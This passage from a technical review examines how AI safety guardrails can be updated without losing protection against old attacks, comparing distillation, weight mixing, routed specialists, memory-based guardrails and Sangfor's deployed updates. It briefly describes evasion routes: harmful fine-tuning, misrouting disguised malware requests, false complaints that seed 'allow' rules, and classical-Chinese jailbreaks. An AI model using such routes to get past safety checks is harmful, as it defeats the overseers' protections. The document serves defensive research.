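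Of the data in these experiments, the partly harmful data most resemble a guardrail update because they directly contradict the old training. DER did well on them because it limited the effect of the new labels, but in a guardrail the new labels are often corrections, and DER limits corrections and attacks alike. If a bank decides to block gambling requests that it used to allow, the old outputs on gambling prompts would weaken the update. The bank would have to remove or relabel those prompts first.

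### Copying the old model where it was right

A low attack success rate is an average, so it can hide many negative flips. Research on reducing the flips themselves began with image classifiers. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i)\right] \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| f_{\text{new}}(x_i) - f_{\text{old}}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

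The penalty keeps the new model's logits close to the old model's on every training image. With α = 1 and β = 5, it counts six times as much on images the old model classified correctly as on the others.

Training the same architecture twice on the same data gave a negative flip rate of 6.44%. Focal distillation cut it to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate. Applying the distillation penalty only to images that the old model got right worked much less well, leaving a rate of 5.25%, because the new model needs the other images to learn how the old one behaves. Setting β as high as 20 was worse than not using distillation, with a negative flip rate of 6.94% and an error rate about 3 points higher.

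These figures are for replacing a model with an equally accurate copy. Focal distillation helped less when the new model had more to learn:

| Update | Flip rate, ordinary training | Flip rate, focal distillation | Reduction | New model's error rate, ordinary and focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and architecture | 6.44% | 2.35% | 63% | 30.3%, 30.5% |
| Larger architecture | 4.89% | 2.92% | 40% | 25.9%, 26.5% |
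| Twice as many images per class | 3.98% | 2.85% | 28% | 23.7%, 24.8% |
| Twice as many classes | 8.05% | 7.37% | 8% | 23.7%, 25.1% |

The third row most resembles a guardrail update that adds training data. The old model's error rate was about 28.5%, so ordinary training improved accuracy by 4.9 points and focal distillation by 3.7. Compared with ordinary training, focal distillation avoided about one negative flip per 100 images but gave up more than two fixes. Whether this is a good trade depends on which flips it avoids. A guardrail's owner might accept it if they were attacks that the guardrail had reliably blocked for a year.

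Yan and colleagues had more success with ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. The negative flip rate between two equally accurate versions fell to 1.70% when each was an ensemble of 16 models, and it was still falling as they added more. They suggest that very large ensembles might eliminate negative flips while still making some errors. Running 16 guardrails on every request would cost roughly 16 times as much as running one.

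### Mixing old and new weights

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* provides the evidence closest to guardrails because it tests text classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used as the basis for classifiers, into classifiers for voice assistant requests, banking questions and news articles. They then added more labelled data of the same kinds and updated each classifier in several ways, with ten random seeds each. Each cell shows accuracy followed by the negative flip rate, both in percent.

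| Version | Assistant requests | Banking questions | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 81.8 / 0 | 82.8 / 0 | 85.0 / 0 |
| Retrained from the base model on all data | 83.4 / 3.3 | 86.2 / 3.0 | 88.0 / 3.4 |
| Old model trained further on all data | 83.2 / 2.8 | 86.3 / 1.6 | 88.3 / 2.4 |
| The same, mixed with the old weights | 83.4 / 1.4 | 85.5 / 0.8 | 88.0 / 1.5 |
| Average of 16 such models, mixed with the old weights | 83.5 / 0.7 | 85.4 / 0.6 | 87.9 / 0.9 |

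The second and third rows differ only in where training started. Continuing from the old model gave about the same accuracy with fewer flips, which counts against the usual form of cumulative retraining, where each round restarts from the base model. Restarting makes it easy to discard a bad round, but a team could also do this by saving every version and continuing from the last good one.

The mixing step takes a weighted average of the old and new weights:

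$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The two-weight guardrail shows why mixing the old and new weights can help. Its old weights were (1, 0). Its new weights, (0.4, 0.6), correctly passed the harmless prompt B but let through an attack with the numbers (1, 0.1) that nobody had stored. With α = 0.1, the mixed weights are (0.46, 0.54). B scores 0.46 and still passes, while the attack scores 0.514 and is blocked again. But the useful range of α is narrow. The attack gets through below about 0.07, and B is blocked again from 0.17 upwards.

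An owner can try many values of α after training, and the mixed model takes no more compute to run than the old one. Testing also takes fewer prompts when fewer verdicts change. On the assistant requests, the share of examples that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right fell from 8.2% to 4.4%. At those rates, ruling out a 1-point loss would take about 2,700 test prompts instead of 5,100.

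Mixing the old and new weights works only if the new model was trained starting from the old one. Models retrained from the base were about three times as far from the old weights as models that started there, and mixing them with the old model gave low accuracy. The two models also need the same architecture so that their weights correspond.

Mixing was less reliable when the update introduced new classes. It still worked well on banking questions, but on news articles it left 3.6% negative flips, about the same as retraining from the base model. On assistant requests it reduced flips from 3.2% to 1.4%, but accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.2%. The old model had never learned the new classes, so accuracy on them dropped quickly as the old weights gained influence. The same could happen when a guardrail is updated for a threat that the old version missed entirely. As α rose, its scores on old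 threats would improve, but it would gradually lose the ability to catch the new one.

Results from chat models also suggest that mixing weights works less well than reusing old data. Alssum and colleagues tested MagMax, which combines the changes from safety training and from the customer's task by keeping the larger change to each weight. The attack success rate on maths was 16.0% with MagMax, compared with 0.5% with DER, which reuses old data.

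### Moving to a new base model

Sometimes an owner wants to replace the language model that the guardrail is built on. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of update with LoRA adapters for several tasks. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy barely changed with the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, going from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong.

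Their remedy is a second round of training for the new adapter. For each token, the adapter learns to match either the old fine-tuned model or the new one:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}_i \,\|\, \text{adapter}_i) + (1-m_i)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}_i \,\|\, \text{adapter}_i)\Big]$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The switch m is 1 if the adapter currently predicts the wrong token and 0 otherwise. When m is 1, the adapter learns from the old model.

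This loss cut the negative flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Higher accuracy alone would have prevented some flips, and Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which adjusts for this, fell only from 52% to 41%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore comes from making fewer errors overall. The drop in flips is still useful to an owner, but it is weaker evidence that the loss itself keeps the two versions consistent.

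As with focal distillation, the method helped least when the new model was much better than the old. When Echterhoff and colleagues updated Phi 1.5 to the stronger Phi 2 on the same test, the method raised the negative flip rate slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. When they updated Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on maths problems, it lowered accuracy by 3 points and removed almost no negative flips. Phi 1 had solved only 3% of those problems, so there were few correct answers to preserve.

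A guardrail would need a different rule for when to copy the old model, because this loss trains the adapter to copy the old model's miss when both fail to catch an attack. Echterhoff and colleagues see a benefit in consistent mistakes because users learn to work around them, but attackers also learn to exploit them. Copying the old model only where it was right would be safer, but when the researchers tried this on a test of everyday physical reasoning, it reduced flips by 20%, compared with 34% for their preferred rule.

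Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, applied a similar idea to training chat models on human preferences. They add a penalty only when the training appears to have made an answer worse. In the version for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of good and bad answers, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\big[\log \pi_0(y|x) - \log \pi(y|x) > \epsilon\big]\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

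L_align is the usual preference loss, π₀ and π are the models before and after the update, and y is the preferred answer to prompt x. The penalty applies if the new model gives y a clearly lower probability than the old one did, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the penalty reduced negative flips in all eight comparisons. The largest drop was on a Chinese dataset about safety and responsibility, from 53.6% to 28.0%. The judge still rated between 16% and 32% of answers lower than the old ones, though these rates aren't comparable with a classifier's error rates. The penalty can also limit improvement. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, it lowered the DPO model's win rate against reference answers from 50.0% to 44.1%.

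In these experiments, the only way to get zero negative flips on test data was to keep the old model. The lowest rate otherwise was 0.5%, on banking questions with added classes, from mixing the old weights with averaged new weights. This mixing reduced the update's accuracy gain from 6.5 points to 5.8.

### Limiting what the update can change

Two methods from 2026 constrain how a chat model may change during fine-tuning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the constraint to how dangerous each training example looks:

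$$L_t = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{new}} + \beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

The risk score s runs from 0 to 1 and comes either from another language model that judges the answers or from a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal representation of the prompt. The model mostly learns the new task from safe examples, but on risky ones β is large and it mostly learns to stay as it was.

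The researchers fine-tuned five chat models on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to about 97% for every model. The adaptive penalty kept the rate between 2% and 9%, close to where it had started. A fixed penalty did nearly as well, keeping the rate between 4% and 14%.

Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions mixed with 1% to 9% harmful examples. The adaptive penalty again kept attack success at or below 9%, compared with 63% to 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over all models and mixtures, the win rate on ordinary instructions was 69% with the penalty and 71% without it. They report slight improvements on the task at higher shares of harmful data, but at the highest share four of the five models did worse with the penalty.

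How well a defence works can depend heavily on the test. With an older method called Lisa, attacks succeeded 1% to 7% of the time when Alssum and colleagues used 10% harmful data, but 63% to 69% of the time when Goel and colleagues used only harmful data. A method that protects a guardrail through one update may therefore fail in the next if the new data are very different.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use a harder constraint. Despite the title, they protect a chat model's refusals and don't train a separate classifier. They run a set of harmful prompts through the model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. They then look for directions that none of these inputs use, and build a projector P that removes everything else. With W the layer's frozen weights and BA the LoRA adapter, the layer's output on the recorded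 inputs is

$$(W + BAP)\,X = WX$$

because PX is zero. However much the adapter changes during training, it has no effect on the prompts used to build P. The method also starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least to the harmful prompts, which should help it learn the new task.

This meets the per-example claim on the stored prompts and, unlike copying the old model, still allows learning. There is no proof that it does so for other harmful prompts, but Zhang and colleagues expect the protection to generalise if the stored prompts cover enough kinds of harm. A Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned this way for three tasks gave harmful answers 2.7% of the time on average, compared with 8.1% for the best previous method. Average task accuracy was also higher, at 64.4% against 62.8%.

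The projector can protect only a small number of prompts exactly. A typical layer in this model takes 4,096 numbers as input for each token, so it has 4,096 independent directions. About 200 prompts of 20 tokens each could use all of them and leave the adapter nothing to change. To protect more prompts, the owner would have to leave unprotected the directions that the old inputs use only slightly, which would make the guarantee approximate.

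Neither method would transfer directly to a guardrail, because both prevent the model from changing its response to harmful prompts. A guardrail update consists largely of harmful prompts that the old version misses. Goel and colleagues' risk score would be highest on those examples, so the guardrail would learn least from them. Zhang and colleagues' projector would block learning about any new attack whose internal representation resembles those of stored attacks. An owner could redefine what to protect, for instance by building the projector only from prompts that the old version classified correctly, including harmless ones. The experiments on chat models don't show how much a guardrail could still learn under that constraint.

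### Learning from the model's own answers

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers during training and gets a reward for good ones. There is a plausible argument that this causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from another source. The model's own answers are already likely under its current weights, so reinforcing the better ones may need only small changes to those weights.

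FlipGuard contains some indirect evidence on whether on-policy training reduces regressions. Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of model with DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is on-policy. Without their extra penalty, PPO produced fewer negative flips than DPO on all four datasets, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The rates were 20% to 38% for PPO and 32% to 54% for DPO. However, DPO isn't supervised fine-tuning, and the two methods also learned different amounts, with DPO having the higher win rate on two of the datasets and PPO on the other two.

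For a guardrail that answers in one word, the argument has a catch. Let p be the probability it gives to the correct verdict, and suppose it gets a reward of 1 for that verdict and 0 otherwise. One training step moves the difference between the two logits by

$$\text{supervised: } \eta\,(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy, on average: } \eta\,p\,(1-p)$$

where η is the step size. If the guardrail already gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, the two steps are nearly equal. If it confidently misses a new attack and p is 0.02, the on-policy step is 50 times smaller, because the guardrail almost never produces the verdict that would earn the reward. It would forget less partly because it learned less about the attacks that made the update necessary.

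A fair comparison would train both guardrails until they detect the new threat equally well, then count negative flips on the old threats. Both should also train on the same old data, which matters for systems like Sangfor's that combine corrective reinforcement learning with cumulative retraining. On-policy training may work better for guardrails that write out their reasoning, since different lines of reasoning can lead to different verdicts, giving the correct verdict more chances to appear.

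## Experiments with specialised models, routers and frozen weights

RouteGuard, built by Mo and colleagues, is the most direct test of specialist models as guardrails. It uses five specialists and a router, and performs better than a single model on some measures and worse on others.

### How RouteGuard works

To train and test the system, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine public safety datasets. They relabelled every conversation using 15 categories of harmful content. Three language models from different companies labelled each conversation, and the researchers accepted a label if all three agreed, so an error shared by all three would stay in the benchmark. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. About half of the conversations are unsafe, and 35% of those fall into more than one category.

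Each specialist is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. It outputs the categories in its domain that a conversation violates, or "none". The router is another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It outputs the domains that need checking, or an empty list if it classifies the conversation as safe.

Mo and colleagues trained each specialist to answer "none" when a conversation is harmful but belongs to another domain. This keeps the specialists from overlapping, but it also removes a backup for when the router chooses the wrong one. If the router sends a request for malware only to the physical-harm specialist, that specialist answers "none", as trained, and the system passes the request as safe.

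The paper's list of the categories each specialist covers leaves out terrorism and organised crime. This is probably a mistake in the write-up. If no specialist had actually covered that category, every specialist would have learned to ignore it.

### Small gains over a single model

Mo and colleagues fine-tuned single models on the same data and tested everything on about 5,200 held-out conversations.

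| System | F1, safe or unsafe | Macro F1 over categories |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, 0.6 billion | 89.81 | 62.65 |
| Specialists with 0.6-billion router | 88.67 | 67.76 |
| Single model, 4 billion | 91.38 | 69.93 |
| Specialists with 4-billion router | 91.45 | 70.24 |
| Single model, 8 billion | 91.26 | 70.54 |
| Specialists with 8-billion router | 91.48 | 70.99 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the 15 categories. Mo and colleagues computed it only on unsafe conversations, so it doesn't fall when a system blocks harmless ones.

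The 8-billion-parameter router gives the best score in both columns, but its macro F1 is only 0.45 points higher than the best single model's. A 7-point improvement in one category would produce that lead, and some categories are tiny, with only 70 conversations in the whole benchmark about child abuse alone. On the safe-or-unsafe verdict, the routed system's accuracy was 89.19%, compared with 88.99% for the single model, a difference of about 10 conversations. The paper reports no repeat runs for these comparisons, so the two systems are best treated as tied.

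With the smallest router, the system was much better at naming categories but worse at deciding whether to block. The published accuracy and F1 are enough to work out how. If E is the number of wrong verdicts and F is the F1 score as a fraction, the number of harmful conversations caught is

$$\text{TP} = \frac{F \cdot E}{2\,(1-F)}$$

By this calculation, the routed system missed about 90 more harmful conversations than the single model of the same size and blocked about 35 fewer harmless ones. For an owner who only needs a verdict, the routed system is probably worse.

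The specialists also add parameters. Five specialists and the smallest router have 3.6 billion in total, and a single 4-billion-parameter model beat them on both measures. Routing can still use less compute, because most live traffic is harmless and would need only the router.

The system depends heavily on that router. Mo and colleagues tested four simpler routers with the same specialists. The best reached an F1 of 82.23 on the safe-or-unsafe verdict, and the worst, which copies the routing of the most similar training conversations, reached 71.45. The specialists' weights were identical throughout, so a bad router update could do similar damage even if all the specialists were frozen.

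### Results on unfamiliar sources

Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, out of training. On these 6,663 conversations, the system with the 8-billion-parameter router had an F1 of 66.33. This was far above the 36.94 of the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard of the same size, but only slightly above the 66.11 that a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored without a router.

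The routed system and Llama Guard nearly tied, but with a different balance of missed harm and false alarms. The routed system's accuracy was higher, at 87.09% against 84.77%. Working back from these figures as before suggests that it caught about 850 harmful conversations, compared with about 990 for Llama Guard, and raised about 300 fewer false alarms. A comparison at the same false positive rate would show whether either is better.

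Qwen3Guard's very low scores may be a regression caused by fine-tuning. When Pham and colleagues tested the original 0.6-billion-parameter version on prompts from the same two datasets, it had F1 scores of about 75 and 79. Larger versions scored 46 and 37 after Mo and colleagues fine-tuned them on GuardZoo. The labels and the mix of examples differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Testing the original larger versions on the relabelled conversations would show whether fine-tuning lowered their scores, and by how much.

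### Where specialists help

Mo and colleagues also compared specialists with single models of the same size, one domain at a time. Each cell shows the specialist's macro F1, then the single model's.

| Domain | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 / 80.6 | 94.9 / 81.6 | 93.6 / 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 / 80.6 | 83.3 / 81.4 | 83.7 / 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 / 73.1 | 80.8 / 78.2 | 80.3 / 78.3 |
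| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 / 82.6 | 81.8 / 82.9 | 83.3 / 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 / 68.9 | 70.7 / 73.5 | 71.8 / 74.2 |

The gain on agent safety is large at every size. It is the paper's best evidence for interference, because the single models trained on the same agent data and still did much worse. Agent logs differ from ordinary conversations and are judged by different rules. But the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that a single model spends most of its training on other things, since the three agent datasets make up only about a tenth of the training pool. Giving agent examples more weight in a single model's training might close part of the gap.

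On social risks, the larger single models scored more than 2 points higher than the specialists. This domain includes hate speech, misinformation and sexual content, which often occur alongside other harms, so a model may learn more about them by training on all domains.

These results suggest using separate specialist models only for domains that look very different from the rest. An owner could use one specialist for agent logs and a general model for conversations. The owner could also route inputs by source, since the software that sends an agent log can label it as one. A fixed rule like this doesn't need training, so fine-tuning on new threats can't make the routing worse.

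Another experiment suggests that some of RouteGuard's gain comes from having several models, whether or not they specialise. Mo and colleagues trained five copies on all the categories, each with a different random seed, and taught a router to choose among them. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, choosing two of these generalists gave a slightly higher macro F1 than the specialists did. With a 4-billion-parameter router, the specialists scored higher.

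### Adding one domain after another

In the experiment closest to a real series of updates, Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one at a time, starting with agent safety and ending with non-violent misconduct. They fine-tuned single models on each new domain. For RouteGuard, they added a specialist for each one and updated the router on 20% of the data from all the domains so far. The single models got worse as domains were added, particularly at identifying categories, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance.

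However, the paper mentions no replay for the single models. If the 20% refers to the whole training set, RouteGuard's router had about 4,100 conversations to learn from by the last update, including many from old domains. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, the architecture and the access to old data:

| | New domain's data only | 20% of data from all domains | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
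| **Single model** | Clear losses | Not reported | Macro F1 of 70.54 (8 billion) |
| **Router and specialists** | Not reported | Smaller losses | Macro F1 of 70.99 (8-billion router) |

The right-hand column comes from the main experiment, where the two designs nearly tied. A single model thus does badly when trained without old data and about as well as RouteGuard when trained with all of it. There is no result for a single model trained with 20% of the old data. Replaying a few hundred prompts prevented most of the damage in chat models, so replaying 4,100 conversations could well remove much of RouteGuard's advantage.

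Mo and colleagues describe the experiment as a "practical adaptation setting" and not as a test of learning without old data. It shows that their procedure works better than naive sequential fine-tuning, which is useful to an owner who would otherwise fine-tune that way, but it doesn't show that routing caused the improvement.

### Routers forget too

Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs*, measured how much a trained router forgets. Their router reads a request and picks the most suitable of more than 2,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It doesn't screen for harm. The researchers added models and requests in four stages, and after each stage they retested the router on the earlier stages.

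The table shows how often the router picked a model from the right domain, such as translation or image classification, and how many points it lost on earlier stages. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Training at each stage | Right domain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 64.3% | 37.2 points |
| New data and 5% of old data | 70.2% | 24.0 points |
| New data and 10% of old data | 75.9% | 13.1 points |
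| New data and 20% of old data | 78.1% | 7.8 points |
| All data so far, continuing from the last router | 81.9% | 0.8 points |

When trained without old data, the router forgot so much that frozen specialists behind it would have been of little use. Even with 20% replay, the share Mo and colleagues used, it lost almost 8 points.

Bell and colleagues reduced forgetting further with a method they call CARvE. It represents each request and each model as a vector (a list of numbers) and picks the model whose vector points in the direction closest to the request's. During an update, it penalises changes to what the router already knows:

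$$L = L_{\text{route}} + \lambda_1\, \underset{m \in \text{old}}{\text{mean}}\left[1 - \cos\left(v_m, v_m^{\text{old}}\right)\right] + \lambda_2\, \text{MSE}\left(W, W^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here L_route is the ordinary training loss, v_m is the vector for model m, and W is a matrix that helps turn requests into vectors. MSE is the mean squared difference, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. CARvE's forgetting was 3.0 points with 20% replay and 5.9 points with 10% replay. At 10% replay, removing the penalty on W raised forgetting to 9.4 points, while removing only the penalty on the vectors raised it to 7.4.

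Keeping the old vectors fixed can't prevent every mistake. Suppose an old request has a similarity of 0.70 to the correct model and less to all the others. If the owner adds a new model with a similarity of 0.75 to the request, the request goes to the new model, even though the old one hasn't changed.

A guardrail's router probably forgets less than these figures suggest. It chooses among about five domains instead of dozens, and RouteGuard's router can select several at once, so a new specialist doesn't have to take inputs away from an old one. But an update could still train the router to select no specialist for an old attack.

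The simplest remedy is to retrain the router on all the old data. Bell and colleagues want to avoid this to save computation, and CARvE with 10% replay took about 45% less than cumulative training. GuardZoo's training set has only about 20,000 conversations, so a guardrail owner who has kept the data gains little by using only a fifth of it. The routing labels also need to be accurate. When Bell and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training labels, the share of requests sent to the right domain fell from 80.7% to 72.1%.

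### Routers that need no training

*Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose language model as the router, with fixed instructions instead of training. The system helps AI agents learn from past work. Before each problem, the router reads short descriptions of the existing stores of experience and either picks one or starts a new one. The researchers mixed 398 problems from seven sources, including poker hands, database queries and bank customer service, and didn't tell the router which source each came from.

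To measure how much routing mistakes lowered scores, they compared the router with a fixed assignment based on each problem's true source. The maximum score for each source was 1. The fixed assignment raised the average score by only 0.008 with Claude Opus 5 and 0.014 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but by about 0.07 with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The router chose both the expected kind of memory and the expected grouping in 79% of cases.

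Because its weights are fixed, this router can't forget through training. Its decisions can still change as the list of stores it reads grows, since an old problem may go to a new store whose description seems more suitable. Philip and colleagues didn't rerun old problems to check how often this happens.

A guardrail owner could use the same approach and add a domain by describing it in the router's instructions. However, calling a large model to route every request would cost far more than running a small guardrail, and the differences between the four models suggest that a small router would make more mistakes. Nobody in this experiment tried to mislead the router, but an attacker could disguise a request for malware as a cookery question so that it never reaches the cybersecurity specialist.

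### Memories of safety checks

Other systems leave all the weights unchanged and store what they learn as text. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that keeps a memory of safety checks for AI agents. When an agent is about to move a file, for instance, the guardrail looks up the checks it has stored for similar actions. One copy of a language model merges repeated checks and adds missing ones. A second copy carries out the checks and deletes any it classifies as redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. If any remaining check fails, the guardrail blocks the action.

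AGrail deletes checks because a guardrail that only added them would block more and more legitimate actions. But deletion can undo earlier learning. Suppose the guardrail has learned to check whether a file already exists at the destination, so that the agent doesn't overwrite it. After a series of moves into empty folders, the model could delete the check as redundant. The guardrail would then allow the next move that overwrites a file.

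AGrail can also lose checks by overwriting them. If a new action's description has a similarity above 0.8 to a stored one, the new entry replaces the old one. Two actions this similar, such as deleting a temporary file and deleting a backup, can still carry different risks.

The order of events affects what such a memory contains. Luo and colleagues shuffled the same web tasks into three different orders. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy averaged 99.1% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the order hardly mattered. With GPT-4o-mini, the average was 72.8% and the standard deviation 8.3 points, so a guardrail built on the weaker model can evidently end up much worse just because it processed the same tasks in a different order.

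Freezing the memory would prevent this but give up much of the benefit. On web tasks like those it had learned from, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.9% with no memory, 70.9% with a frozen memory and 84.1% with one that kept updating.

Luo and colleagues also took a memory built on web tasks, used it for hospital record requests and let it keep updating. Performance didn't drop with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 5.6% with GPT-4o. This experiment appears to measure whether old checks interfere with a new task. To test for forgetting, they would have needed to run the updated memory on the web tasks again, and they don't report doing so.

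### Rules learned from users' reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that is slower to rely on what it learns. Users report the guardrail's mistakes, and each night a language model turns the day's reports into at most three general rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". For each new request, the system retrieves rules on similar subjects and adds them to the guardrail's context. If it finds none that are reliable enough, the guardrail decides as it would without the memory.

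With this fallback, regressions can occur only on requests for which the system retrieves something. The fallback will probably apply less often as the system stores more rules.

LiSA counts the evidence for each general rule (s) and against it (c), and computes a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right:

$$\text{confidence} = \text{5th percentile of } \text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c)$$

The Beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given the counts. A rule's confidence is the 5th percentile of this distribution, which equals 0.05^(1/(s + 1)) when s reports support the rule and none contradict it. The confidence is 0.22 with one supporting report, 0.549 with four and 0.607 with five. LiSA uses a rule only if its confidence is at least 0.55, so a rule with no contradicting reports needs five supporting ones.

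General rules can be too broad, so LiSA also writes narrow ones. It groups similar past cases, and if a group contains both requests the guardrail should allow and requests it should refuse, LiSA describes how the two kinds differ.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks, two of privacy decisions and one of harmful tasks for AI agents. On each simulated day, the guardrail handled 50 or 60 requests and then received corrections for its mistakes. In some runs, the researchers flipped a share of these corrections to imitate mistaken users. The table gives the final macro F1 on separate test cases, averaged over the three benchmarks.

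| Method | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged guardrail | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| AGrail | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Stored cases (Synapse) | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| General rules (ReasoningBank) | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

Synapse and ReasoningBank are memory systems for AI agents that Kim and colleagues adapted for this test. General rules helped more than stored cases when the reports were correct, but bad reports were also more damaging to them, because one bad rule can change many verdicts. LiSA kept most of its gain despite bad reports. Its confidence requirement matters, since without it the score with 20% of reports flipped would have been 85.4.

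These are large improvements from very little feedback, but they are limited evidence about regressions because each run learned from and was tested on the same benchmark. The researchers didn't check whether rules about privacy changed verdicts on other threats, such as requests for weapons. They also didn't count negative flips. With correct reports, LiSA got roughly 4% of the test cases wrong at the end, so the negative flip rate on those cases can't have been much higher. The researchers also didn't compare LiSA with a fine-tuned guardrail, so we can't conclude from this experiment that memory is the better way to adapt.

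LiSA's confidence requirement is weaker than it looks because a new rule's initial support is the number of that day's reports with the same correct verdict, whatever they were about. Suppose users report eight mistakes in a day, and in seven of them the guardrail refused a harmless request. Every "allow" rule written that night starts with seven reports for it and one against, which is enough for the system to use it immediately, even if only one report was about the rule's subject.

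The narrow rules have no confidence requirement. A group needs only one case of each kind, so a single false report beside a correct one can produce a narrow rule. The system shows the guardrail how much evidence supports each narrow rule, which may limit the harm.

Live reports would also differ from the simulated ones, which covered every mistake of both kinds. Customers have a reason to complain when the guardrail blocks a harmless request, but attackers have no reason to report that their requests got through. Real reports would therefore tend to produce "allow" rules, and attackers could file false complaints to get more of them. Before relying on LiSA, an owner would need to add missed attacks from other sources, such as hired testers. Kim and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for the system as a whole.

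### Policies and examples that the guardrail reads

A guardrail like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input, so its owner can respond to a new threat by adding a sentence to the policy, and can remove it just as easily. But the new sentence can also affect verdicts on unrelated requests, because the model processes the whole policy before every verdict.

Exceptions to a policy are particularly risky. Suppose a bank's policy forbids help with gambling, and the bank adds a sentence allowing customers to ask about gambling payments on their own accounts. The guardrail may now treat a request for ways to disguise such payments, which it used to refuse, as a permitted question about an account. The update would then have caused a regression, even though the new sentence is sensible and the model's weights haven't changed.

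The owner can prevent this by checking each rule in a separate call to the model and blocking the request if any call finds a violation:

$$\text{block}(x) = f(r_1, x)\ \text{or}\ f(r_2, x)\ \text{or}\ \dots\ \text{or}\ f(r_k, x)$$

Here f is the model's verdict on request x under rule r. Adding a rule adds a call without changing the others, so no old detection is lost, provided the model always gives the same answer for the same text. As with specialists that all run on every input, this takes more computation and produces more false positives. An exception has to go in the same call as the rule it modifies, but then the owner only has to retest that rule.

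Stored examples can offer a similar guarantee if the guardrail counts their labels as votes instead of asking a language model to interpret the examples. A nearest-neighbour guardrail converts each prompt into a vector with a frozen model, finds the k most similar stored examples, and takes a majority vote of their labels. New examples can still change the verdict on an old attack. Suppose k is 3 and an attack's nearest neighbours are two harmful examples, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.85, and a harmless one at 0.80. The guardrail blocks the attack by two votes to one. If the owner then stores two harmless examples to fix a false positive, and their similarities to the attack are 0.88 and 0.87, they displace the neighbours at 0.85 and 0.80. The vote becomes two to one for "safe" and the attack gets through.

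Storing only harmful examples can't cause this kind of loss. A new harmful example either falls outside the k nearest or replaces one of them, so the number of harmful votes never falls. The only errors it can add are false positives. Storing harmless examples removes false positives at the risk of letting attacks through.

Because the vectors are fixed, the owner can also identify exactly which prompts in an archive of old attacks have a new example among their nearest neighbours. Only the verdicts on those prompts can change, so the owner can check them all before release. Fine-tuning provides no comparable way to identify which verdicts could change.

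## Evidence from systems in use

Most experiments on updating a guardrail test a single update, but a company that runs a guardrail has to update it repeatedly, against threats it didn't choose. Ming and colleagues describe in unusual detail six updates to Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail between April and June 2026.

### Six updates to one guardrail

Sangfor trained version 0 of its guardrail on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English and put it into production on March 30, 2026. Each later version added protection against one threat that had been getting past the deployed guardrail. Three of the threats are jailbreaks, and three are kinds of harm that the guardrail had not been trained to detect. The table gives the size of each test set and the F1 score at three points.

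| Version and new threat | Harmful / harmless test cases | F1, version 0 | F1 when learned | F1, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 1,039 / 898 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2. False claims about which country a place belongs to | 2,034 / 1,795 | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
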